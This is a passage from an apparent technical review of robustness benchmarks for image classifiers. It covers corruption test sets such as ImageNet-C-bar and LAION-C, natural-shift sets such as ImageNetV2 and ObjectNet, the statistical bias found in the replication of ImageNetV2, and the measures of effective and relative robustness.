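where $\bar f_{\mathrm{scheme}}$ is the average description of the scheme's alterations and $\bar f_{\mathrm{corruption}}$ that of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues showed why this is the wrong measure. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily. But the error stayed low until the share was nearly zero. A network apparently needs only a few noisy examples to learn to cope with noise.

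They therefore measured the distance to the closest alteration in a large sample A from the scheme, which they call the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\|f(a)-\bar f_{\mathrm{corruption}}\|$$

An augmentation scheme that produces something like motion blur in one of every thousand images has a small minimal sample distance to motion blur, even if its other alterations look nothing like blur.

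Next they tested whether this distance predicts error. They formed every possible subset of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and was 0.90 for impulse noise. Distance was a weaker predictor for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

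Mintun and colleagues also varied which AugMix alterations they used to train the network. Normal training uses about five million different alterations, but around 1,000 chosen at random worked just as well. When they chose the alterations closest to the test corruptions, about 100 were enough to beat the full method. Using only the most distant alterations lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

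### How much of the gain survives

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither ImageNet-C nor the training images. Mintun and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-C-bar, to check this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten, each about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary training. From these they selected the ten corruptions generally farthest from anything in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards, plasma noise and the rippled light seen through water. They fixed this procedure before looking at any training method's results.

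The table shows errors in percent for ResNet-50, and how far each method improves on ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
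| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method kept only part of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, look equally good on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on ImageNet-C-bar. ANT is slightly ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C but behind it on ImageNet-C-bar. The comparison is less exact for the last three rows, because Mintun and colleagues used networks that others had trained with different settings.

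Five strong networks that don't rely mainly on altered training pictures did not do consistently worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C. Their changes in error ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.1. This suggests that the new set is not simply harder for any good network, and it supports the view that the augmentation methods lost ground because their training pictures resembled ImageNet-C.

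Even the gains that remain depend on which corruptions are in the set. All the methods did better on blue noise sample, which resembles impulse noise although the distance measure places the two far apart. If blue noise sample and checkerboard are excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix is still modestly better, at 54.3%. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points but on inverse sparkles by only 2.3.

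Mintun and colleagues compare a set of corruptions to a very small dataset. ImageNet-C has millions of pictures but only 15 types of corruption, a small number for judging how robust a method is to corruptions in general. They recommend tuning methods on one group of corruptions and testing them on a dissimilar group. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this. For training, they favour applying many dissimilar alterations to the images, since this usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

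### Corruptions in web images

Researchers can list the alterations they add to ImageNet training pictures, but not those already present in a web-scale collection, where many pictures are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found examples from all four groups of corruptions.

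The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how much they contribute to a model's score. The experiment with impulse noise and motion blur suggests that even a small share could be enough. But one of the five strong networks that Mintun and colleagues tested had been trained on Instagram pictures, and its error rose only from 38.1% on ImageNet-C to 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. If its main advantage had been familiarity with common corruptions, its error would probably have risen more. This is only one network, however, and its training pictures may well have included effects found in ImageNet-C-bar, such as sparkles.

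Li and colleagues responded by designing six distortions that should be very rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other pictures.
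- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

The study applied corruptions at five strengths to ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, which gave more than 130,000 test images. It tested 58 vision models on them.

To compare the test sets with the web collection, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of a network's features on two collections:

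$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With features from a CLIP model, the distance (FID) from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This is evidence that LAION-C as a whole is less like web images than ImageNet-C is. But the FID compares whole collections, much like the distance between averages that Mintun and colleagues rejected. A test set of only blurred pictures would be far from LAION even if LAION contained millions of blurred pictures. The distance from each distortion to the nearest training pictures would better measure whether a model has seen something similar.

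### Whether a hard test is an unfamiliar one

Li and colleagues also infer that LAION-C is probably further from the training data than ImageNet-C, because models do well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. This inference is weaker, because a test can be hard for other reasons, such as the distortion hiding the object. At the highest strength, Stickers covers about 92% of the object and Geometric Shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues also set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess, which means some of the low scores are by design.

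To check whether the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, they fine-tuned a large model, pretrained on LAION, on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy in percent.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
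| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the pictures clearly remain solvable, though the strongest Mosaic and Stickers images may be exceptions. On the strongest Mosaic images, the model reached only 48% accuracy even after this training. But the check doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the low initial scores, because training improves performance on hard tasks as well as unfamiliar ones. An unusual distortion can also be easy, since the model got 88.2% right on the Luminance Checkerboard before any of this training.

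Another comparison uses networks trained only on ImageNet, to which both test sets are unfamiliar. A standard ResNet-50 gets about 39% on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes. A more recently trained ResNet-50 gets only 19.9% on LAION-C, even though it has just 16 classes to choose from. Training on web images cannot explain that difference, so LAION-C must be harder in itself. Mintun and colleagues avoided such a difference in difficulty by making their two test sets equally hard for a network with ordinary training.

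### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes.

| Accuracy (%) | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
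| Vertical Lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The best vision models beat the best person overall, though people were slightly ahead on Mosaic and about level with the models on Glitched and Vertical Lines. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, came close to the best person's average. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were more robust than the networks of that time to nearly all the distortions they tried.

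Higher accuracy need not mean that models recognize objects as people do. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, a model may still find a strip of water in the background. Li and colleagues compared mistakes with a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. The models scored between about 0.15 and 0.45, so they often failed on different pictures from the human participants. Using the background is a fair way to identify a boat in these pictures, but it would be less reliable for a boat on a trailer.

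### Rankings that depend on the corruption

Someone choosing between models may care more about their ranking than their accuracy. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two test sets rank about 83% of pairs of models in the same order, so ImageNet-C is a useful but imperfect guide to which models will do better on LAION-C.

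The order can also change within a single kind of shift as it gets stronger. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to produce pictures with 14 kinds of change, eight of style and six of weather. For each change and class, they trained a small add-on to the generator, with a dial s that sets its strength:

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$$

Here θ stands for the generator's original weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$ for the add-on. Increasing s can take a scene from light to heavy snow while keeping much of its layout. The generator sometimes leaves out the object, so these images were filtered out. Human viewers judged that about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class.

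Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The designs they compared ranked in the same order at every strength of the cartoon style. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of patches, lost the least accuracy at low strength but did worse than other designs at high strength. An average over all strengths would not show this reversal.

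They also recorded the lowest strength at which a model gets a picture wrong. Failures built up gradually with snow, but many came at about the same strength with the cartoon style, perhaps because the models began to answer "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's classes. That answer is a reasonable description of a cartoon of a dog but counts as an error, so some of the measured loss may come from the labels.

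### Multimodal models in 2026

Researchers now apply ImageNet-C-style corruptions to multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts them into a fixed procedure for many benchmarks. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports results on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. Blur lowered accuracy from 59.3% at the mildest strength to 55.3% at the strongest. Accuracy did not decline steadily under the other four, and with overexposure it rose from 56.8% to 60.5%.

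The same experiments tested two remedies. Repairing the model's internal representation of the corrupted image raised accuracy in seven of the 15 conditions and lowered it in six. Adapting how the model uses that representation raised accuracy more consistently, in 13 conditions, but by at most 1.6 points.

Other studies also found that robustness varies between corruptions and between models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions, in which the design of the image network strongly affected robustness to blur. It also cites MMRobust-Bench, which applied 14 corruptions to seven benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. A buyer who expects blurred pictures would therefore do better to test models on blur than to choose the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

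## New photographs of the same classes, and how robustness is separated from accuracy

Corruption tests alter existing photographs. In ordinary use, a classifier labels new photographs, taken by other people, of other objects in other places. Researchers have built several test sets of such photographs for ImageNet's classes. More accurate models usually score higher on these sets too, so researchers needed a measure that separates robustness from accuracy.

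### ImageNetV2

The simplest way to check an ImageNet score is to collect new test pictures the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this as closely as they could. They followed the original search process on the photo-sharing site Flickr and took only pictures uploaded around the same time as the old ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked out those that showed a given class, such as goldfish.

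At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who picked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognize it as an example of its class. The grids also contained pictures from the original validation set, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then chose ten new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies to the old ones. These 10,000 pictures make up ImageNetV2.

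Models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line summarizes the results well (in percent):

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}}-20.2$$

Chance cannot explain the drop, since with 10,000 pictures it should move a score by at most about one point in 19 test sets out of 20. The slope of 1.11 means that better models lost slightly less. If years of tuning on the same validation set had inflated the original scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune. Tuning could still have inflated all the scores equally, but Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new pictures are slightly harder than the old ones, despite their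 efforts to match them.

They also made two other test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, which show how much the choice of pictures matters.

| Version | Pictures chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (the usual ImageNetV2) | ten that match the old pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | ten with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
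| TopImages | the ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Recht and colleagues checked the labels in all three versions of the new test set by hand, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between versions. That is about the same as the gap between the worst and best networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few designs that match its accuracy. A claim that a model is "75% accurate on ImageNet's classes" therefore means little without a description of how the pictures were chosen.

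### Bias in the replication

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that ImageNetV2 was harder than the original validation set, because matching pictures on a noisy measurement introduces a bias. By these measurements, ImageNetV2 should have been slightly easier, since its average selection frequency was 0.73 and that of the original validation pictures was 0.71.

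They explain the bias with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the few fair coins that landed heads every time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but on later flips the fair coins will land heads only half the time.

Selection frequencies based on ten workers are noisy in the same way. Many Flickr search results are poor examples of their class, so if three quarters of the workers picked a new picture, that frequency was probably a bit too high. The old pictures had already passed ImageNet's own check, so the same measured frequency was more likely to be too low for one of them. Matching on measured frequency therefore pairs a new picture with an old one that is a better example of its class.

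Engstrom and colleagues give a simplified model of the effect. Let s be a picture's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would pick it, and let n be the number of workers who actually judged it. If certain standard curves describe the old pictures and the Flickr candidates, the matched set has the distribution

$$p_{\mathrm{new}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{old}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{Flickr}}(s)$$

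where α and β set the shape of the curves. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the matched set is a blend of 71% old distribution and 29% unfiltered Flickr candidates. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers removes it entirely.

To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were harder for people to match to their labels. Both figures are higher than in the original experiment, probably because they accepted only workers with a good record. The bias also appeared in the original data, where the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when they repeated the matching with five judgements per picture instead of ten.

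They then estimated how accurate models would be on a version of ImageNetV2 whose true selection frequencies matched those of the old pictures. Using the new measurements to give easier pictures more weight cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The measurements are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for the noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points with one statistical method and 3.6 with another. The bias accounts for about 8 of the original 11.7 points under the lower estimate, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points.

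The cause of the remaining drop is unknown. Some of it may be further bias, since two groups of workers, years apart, approved the old pictures, while only one group approved the new ones. The correction also lowers the slope of the line to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. Better models may therefore have no extra advantage on new pictures, but there is still no sign that they overfitted the old ones.

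This doesn't change models' scores on ImageNetV2, but it changes what the drop means, because most of it now seems to come from pictures that are less typical of their class. A good classifier could still label such pictures correctly. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate at labelling ImageNetV2 as ImageNet.

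### Test sets that change more

ImageNetV2 was meant to change as little as possible. Other test sets keep ImageNet's classes but deliberately change the kind of picture.

| Test set | Pictures | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | photographs of objects in a variety of scenes; 113 classes shared with ImageNet | viewpoint, rotation and background |
| ImageNet-A | web photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled; 200 classes | difficulty for that network |
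| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions; 200 classes | the medium |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches; all 1,000 classes | the medium |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | neighbouring video frames; 30 and 24 broad classes | small changes from frame to frame |

In ordinary photographs, chairs usually stand upright on a floor, so a classifier may rely on the floor or the usual angle. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet in 2019 to remove such regularities by controlling the viewpoint, rotation and background of each object. A chair might lie on its side on a bed. A later reanalysis found some doubtful labels in ObjectNet, but accuracy still dropped substantially after allowing for them.

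ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test whether a model recognizes a class in a medium it has rarely seen. ImageNet's workers were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so a network trained only on ImageNet has had little chance to learn what a painted goldfish looks like.

The video sets contain short runs of frames that look nearly the same to people. Each run has a central frame, called the anchor, and up to 20 of its neighbours. A model gets credit for a run only if it labels every frame correctly. Researchers can also use the anchor frames alone, as a set of ordinary pictures.

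### Effective robustness

Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points while A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues use this pair to argue that accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness, because it mixes robustness with general accuracy. The size of the drop has a similar problem, since it varies with accuracy even among ordinary models. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet loses 12.5 points and the best networks lose less than 11.

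Their solution is to compare each model with what one would expect from its ordinary accuracy. They took 78 standard models, which had trained only on ImageNet and without any special method for robustness, and plotted accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy. A curve through these points gives the baseline β(x), the expected accuracy under shift of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x:

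$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x))=w\cdot\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The numbers w and b come from the fit. The logit scale stretches both ends of the range, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. It also keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, whereas the straight line for ImageNetV2 above would predict a negative accuracy for any model scoring below 18% on ImageNet.

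Effective robustness is the distance from the baseline:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is a model's ordinary accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy under shift. To apply this to models A and B, take an invented baseline with w = 0.8 and b = −0.31. The logit of 0.80 is 1.39, which the baseline turns into 0.80, and that is the logit of 0.69. A standard model as accurate as A should therefore score 69% under shift.

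| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 69 | +6 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 81 | −5 |

Model B is one point more accurate than A under shift, yet A is more robust by 11 points.

The measure is useful only if standard models lie close to the baseline, and on most of the natural test sets they do. The share of the variation that the fit explains (r²) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for those of YTBB-Robust. The last fit is probably looser because YTBB-Robust's categories do not match ImageNet's well. Both video sets are also small, with 1,109 and 2,530 pictures. Similar trends hold for many other shifts, but not all.

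Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a trend could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty d, every classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a correct label is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

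Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies on two test sets gives two linear functions of the same skill, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The inverse of Φ has nearly the same shape as the logit. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation. It suggests that a model that departs from the line has some advantage on the shifted pictures beyond general skill.

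Effective robustness also largely avoids the problem that Engstrom and colleagues found, because if ImageNetV2 is harder than its makers intended, every model's score falls and so does the baseline they are compared with.

### What extra training data adds

Taori and colleagues measured 204 models, including 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness. On ImageNetV2, nearly every model was within two points of the baseline. Most of these methods made little difference on the natural test sets, and a model's robustness to corruptions at best weakly predicted its robustness on those sets.

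Among the more accurate models, those with the highest effective robustness were trained on much more data than ImageNet. But the gains on ImageNetV2 were small, and some models trained on extra data had no gain.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | a larger ImageNet with 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram pictures | about 1.5 |
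| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million pictures collected by Google | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million pictures | −0.23 |

The EfficientNet, the most accurate of these, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, 1.1 fewer than the predicted 8.6.

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, since the EfficientNet and the ResNet-101 used the same 300 million pictures. They differ in both design and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. Five networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has more than 21,000 classes, all fell below the baseline, by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

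Taori and colleagues also trained networks on parts of ImageNet, using as little as 1/32 of the pictures or 125 of the 1,000 classes. Less data made the networks less accurate, but they stayed on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift. At least for datasets up to the size of ImageNet, more pictures of the same kind apparently raise accuracy under shift only as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts. Larger collections may help mainly because they are more varied.

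Results on the renditions in ImageNet-R seem to support this. Models trained on extra data had effective robustness of up to 29.1 points there, far more than on ImageNetV2. The models that gained most were trained on Instagram pictures or on Google's collection of 300 million images, while several trained on other large collections gained nothing. But Taori and colleagues did not know how many paintings and sketches the Instagram and Google collections contain. If they contain many, ImageNet-R is a much smaller shift for those models than for models trained on ImageNet alone.

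### Filtering by one model's mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading many labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and keeping those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. This method, called adversarial filtering, yields a set of real, unaltered pictures that is very hard for the network used for the filtering.

The plot of accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet bends sharply at the ResNet-50. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above the bend, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet goes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted a separate baseline on each side of the bend because a single line would fit badly.

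The bend comes largely from how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the pictures. They removed the ones that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, and weaker networks tend to fail on the same pictures as the ResNet-50. Stronger networks get some of the remaining pictures right, and their scores rise quickly. If the filter had used a different network, the bend would presumably have appeared at that network's accuracy.

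A low score on an adversarially filtered set is therefore weak evidence that the pictures are hard for classifiers in general. Swag, a filtered test in which language models choose a plausible continuation of a described scene, is a similar case. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. On the unfiltered image sets, models start with smaller drops in accuracy but close the gap slowly. Progress on ImageNet-A may thus reflect how far models have moved beyond the ResNet-50 more than how well they handle unusual photographs.

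### Relative robustness

A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy under shift. On the invented baseline, a standard model with 88% ordinary accuracy would score 78% on the shifted set. If a training method turned it into model A, with 80% ordinary accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy, its effective robustness would rise from 0 to 6 points, but its shifted accuracy would fall by 3 points.

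Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model f′ that results from applying a method to model f, it is

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

In the example, τ is 75 − 78, or −3 points. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive. Relative robustness alone isn't enough either, because a method that raises accuracy on every kind of picture would have a positive τ without making the model any more robust than its accuracy predicts.

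The ResNet-152 with the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 scores 76.2% on ImageNet, while the standard ResNet-152 scores 78.3%. That loss of ordinary accuracy roughly cancels its advantage over the baseline, so the two should be about equally accurate on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 first trained on Instagram pictures beat the standard ResNet-50 in both ordinary accuracy (81.2% vs. 76.1%) and effective robustness (1.4 points vs. −0.8).

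The two measures conflict most clearly for adversarially trained models on video. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the tiny alterations in adversarial examples. Neighbouring video frames also differ only slightly, which is a reason to expect this training to help. In this test, ordinary accuracy is measured on the anchor frames, and accuracy under shift is the share of runs of neighbouring frames in which the model labels every frame correctly.

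| Average for adversarially trained models (points) | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness, all designs | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Effective robustness, ResNet-50 only | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Relative robustness, ResNet-50 only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

Adversarial training made predictions steadier from frame to frame than the models' accuracy would suggest, but it also greatly lowers ordinary accuracy. Three of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s score between 48% and 62% on ImageNet, against 76% for the standard one. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the steadier predictions did not make up for this loss, so the standard network would be better for labeling video correctly.

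The same kind of training can help on another test set. One adversarially trained network, with added layers that remove noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points on ImageNet-R. On video, the EfficientNet trained with extra data had high accuracy and an effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust.

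### Models with different training data

Effective robustness depends on which test set is used to measure ordinary accuracy. For a network trained on ImageNet, the obvious choice is the ImageNet validation set. Researchers usually used the same set for CLIP-style models, which learn from pictures and captions on the web and may never have trained on ImageNet, and by that measure these models looked remarkably robust.

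Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ordinary test can reverse which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, another large collection, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test. They then made another ordinary test from held-out YFCC pictures, using the captions to assign ImageNet labels, and with this test the ImageNet models were mostly more robust.

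The reversal happens because a model tends to score lower on an ordinary test that does not match its training data. The lower score leads to a lower prediction for the shifted test, which the model then beats. Part of its apparent robustness therefore comes from the mismatch between its training data and the ordinary test.

Shi and colleagues propose predicting accuracy under shift from both ordinary tests at once:

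$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x,y))=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b$$

where x is accuracy on one ordinary test and y is accuracy on the other. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. They fitted it to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two.

The change made the largest difference for models trained on 15 million web pictures from LAION. The baseline explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R when ImageNet was the only ordinary test, and 98% when both tests were used. Across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to about zero, and that of the ImageNet models rose from −5.05 to about zero.

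These models helped determine the plane, so one would expect them to lie fairly close to it. Models left out of the fit are a better test. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. The lower average includes 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and slightly negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, so the plane did not explain everything. Some CLIP models were also trained further on ImageNet with a method that averages the weights from before and after. Their average was still 4.7 points, though Shi and colleagues are unsure what the right ordinary test is for a model with averaged weights.

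CLIP models are just as accurate on sketches despite this result, so someone who needs to label sketches can reasonably choose one, whatever the reason for its accuracy. The two-test baseline matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether learning from captions makes a model robust in a way that ordinary training doesn't. Shi and colleagues found that learning from captions mostly doesn't do this, once they accounted for the models' training data.

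Their method requires a test set drawn from each model's training data, which outsiders cannot make if the developer keeps the data private. It also assumes that the ordinary tests resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted one. ImageNet-Sketch may no longer be out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web.

### Another measure with the same name

Researchers still use these test sets without measuring effective robustness. For example, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) report in *Benefit of Structured Representations* that a standard network beat their version with built-in handling of rotated images by 4.45 points on ImageNetV2. This difference in accuracy under shift does not by itself show which network is more robust.

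Papers also differ in what they mean by "effective robustness". Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses the term for accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy, and notes that this differs from the usual definition. Laugros and colleagues used the same kind of ratio for corruptions. Model A would score 75/80, or 0.94, and model B 76/90, or 0.84, so in this example A is more robust under both definitions.

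The two measures can disagree when models differ in ordinary accuracy. On the invented baseline, standard models with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90% score 69% and 81% under shift. Both have an effective robustness of zero in the original sense, but their ratios of shifted to ordinary accuracy are 0.86 and 0.90, so the more accurate model appears more robust. Ponnock ran into this problem when training small networks to copy which parts of a picture another network of the same size attends to. The ratio rose with longer training, but the distance from a fitted baseline fell.

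## Whether robustness to corruptions extends to natural changes in images

Corruption sets are easy to make because a program can blur or darken pictures that already have labels. Natural test sets need new photographs and people to check them. If robustness to artificial corruptions predicted how well a model handles new cameras, places and subjects, researchers could do much of their testing without collecting new photographs. Two groups studied this at about the same time and reached conclusions that seem opposite.

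### Correlations across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruption tests, several adversarial attacks and the natural test sets. They calculated each model's effective robustness (accuracy beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts) on each natural set and its average effective robustness to the corruptions. They then correlated the corruption average with the result for each natural set, across all models except the standard ones, which define the baseline.

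| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. For the two sets of video frames, the shares are 37% and 27%.

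The ImageNetV2 figure would probably have been low whatever measure the researchers had used for comparison, because nearly all models lie so close to the baseline on that test set that there is little real variation to predict. The result still shows that many models had become much more robust to corruptions without becoming noticeably more robust on ImageNetV2.

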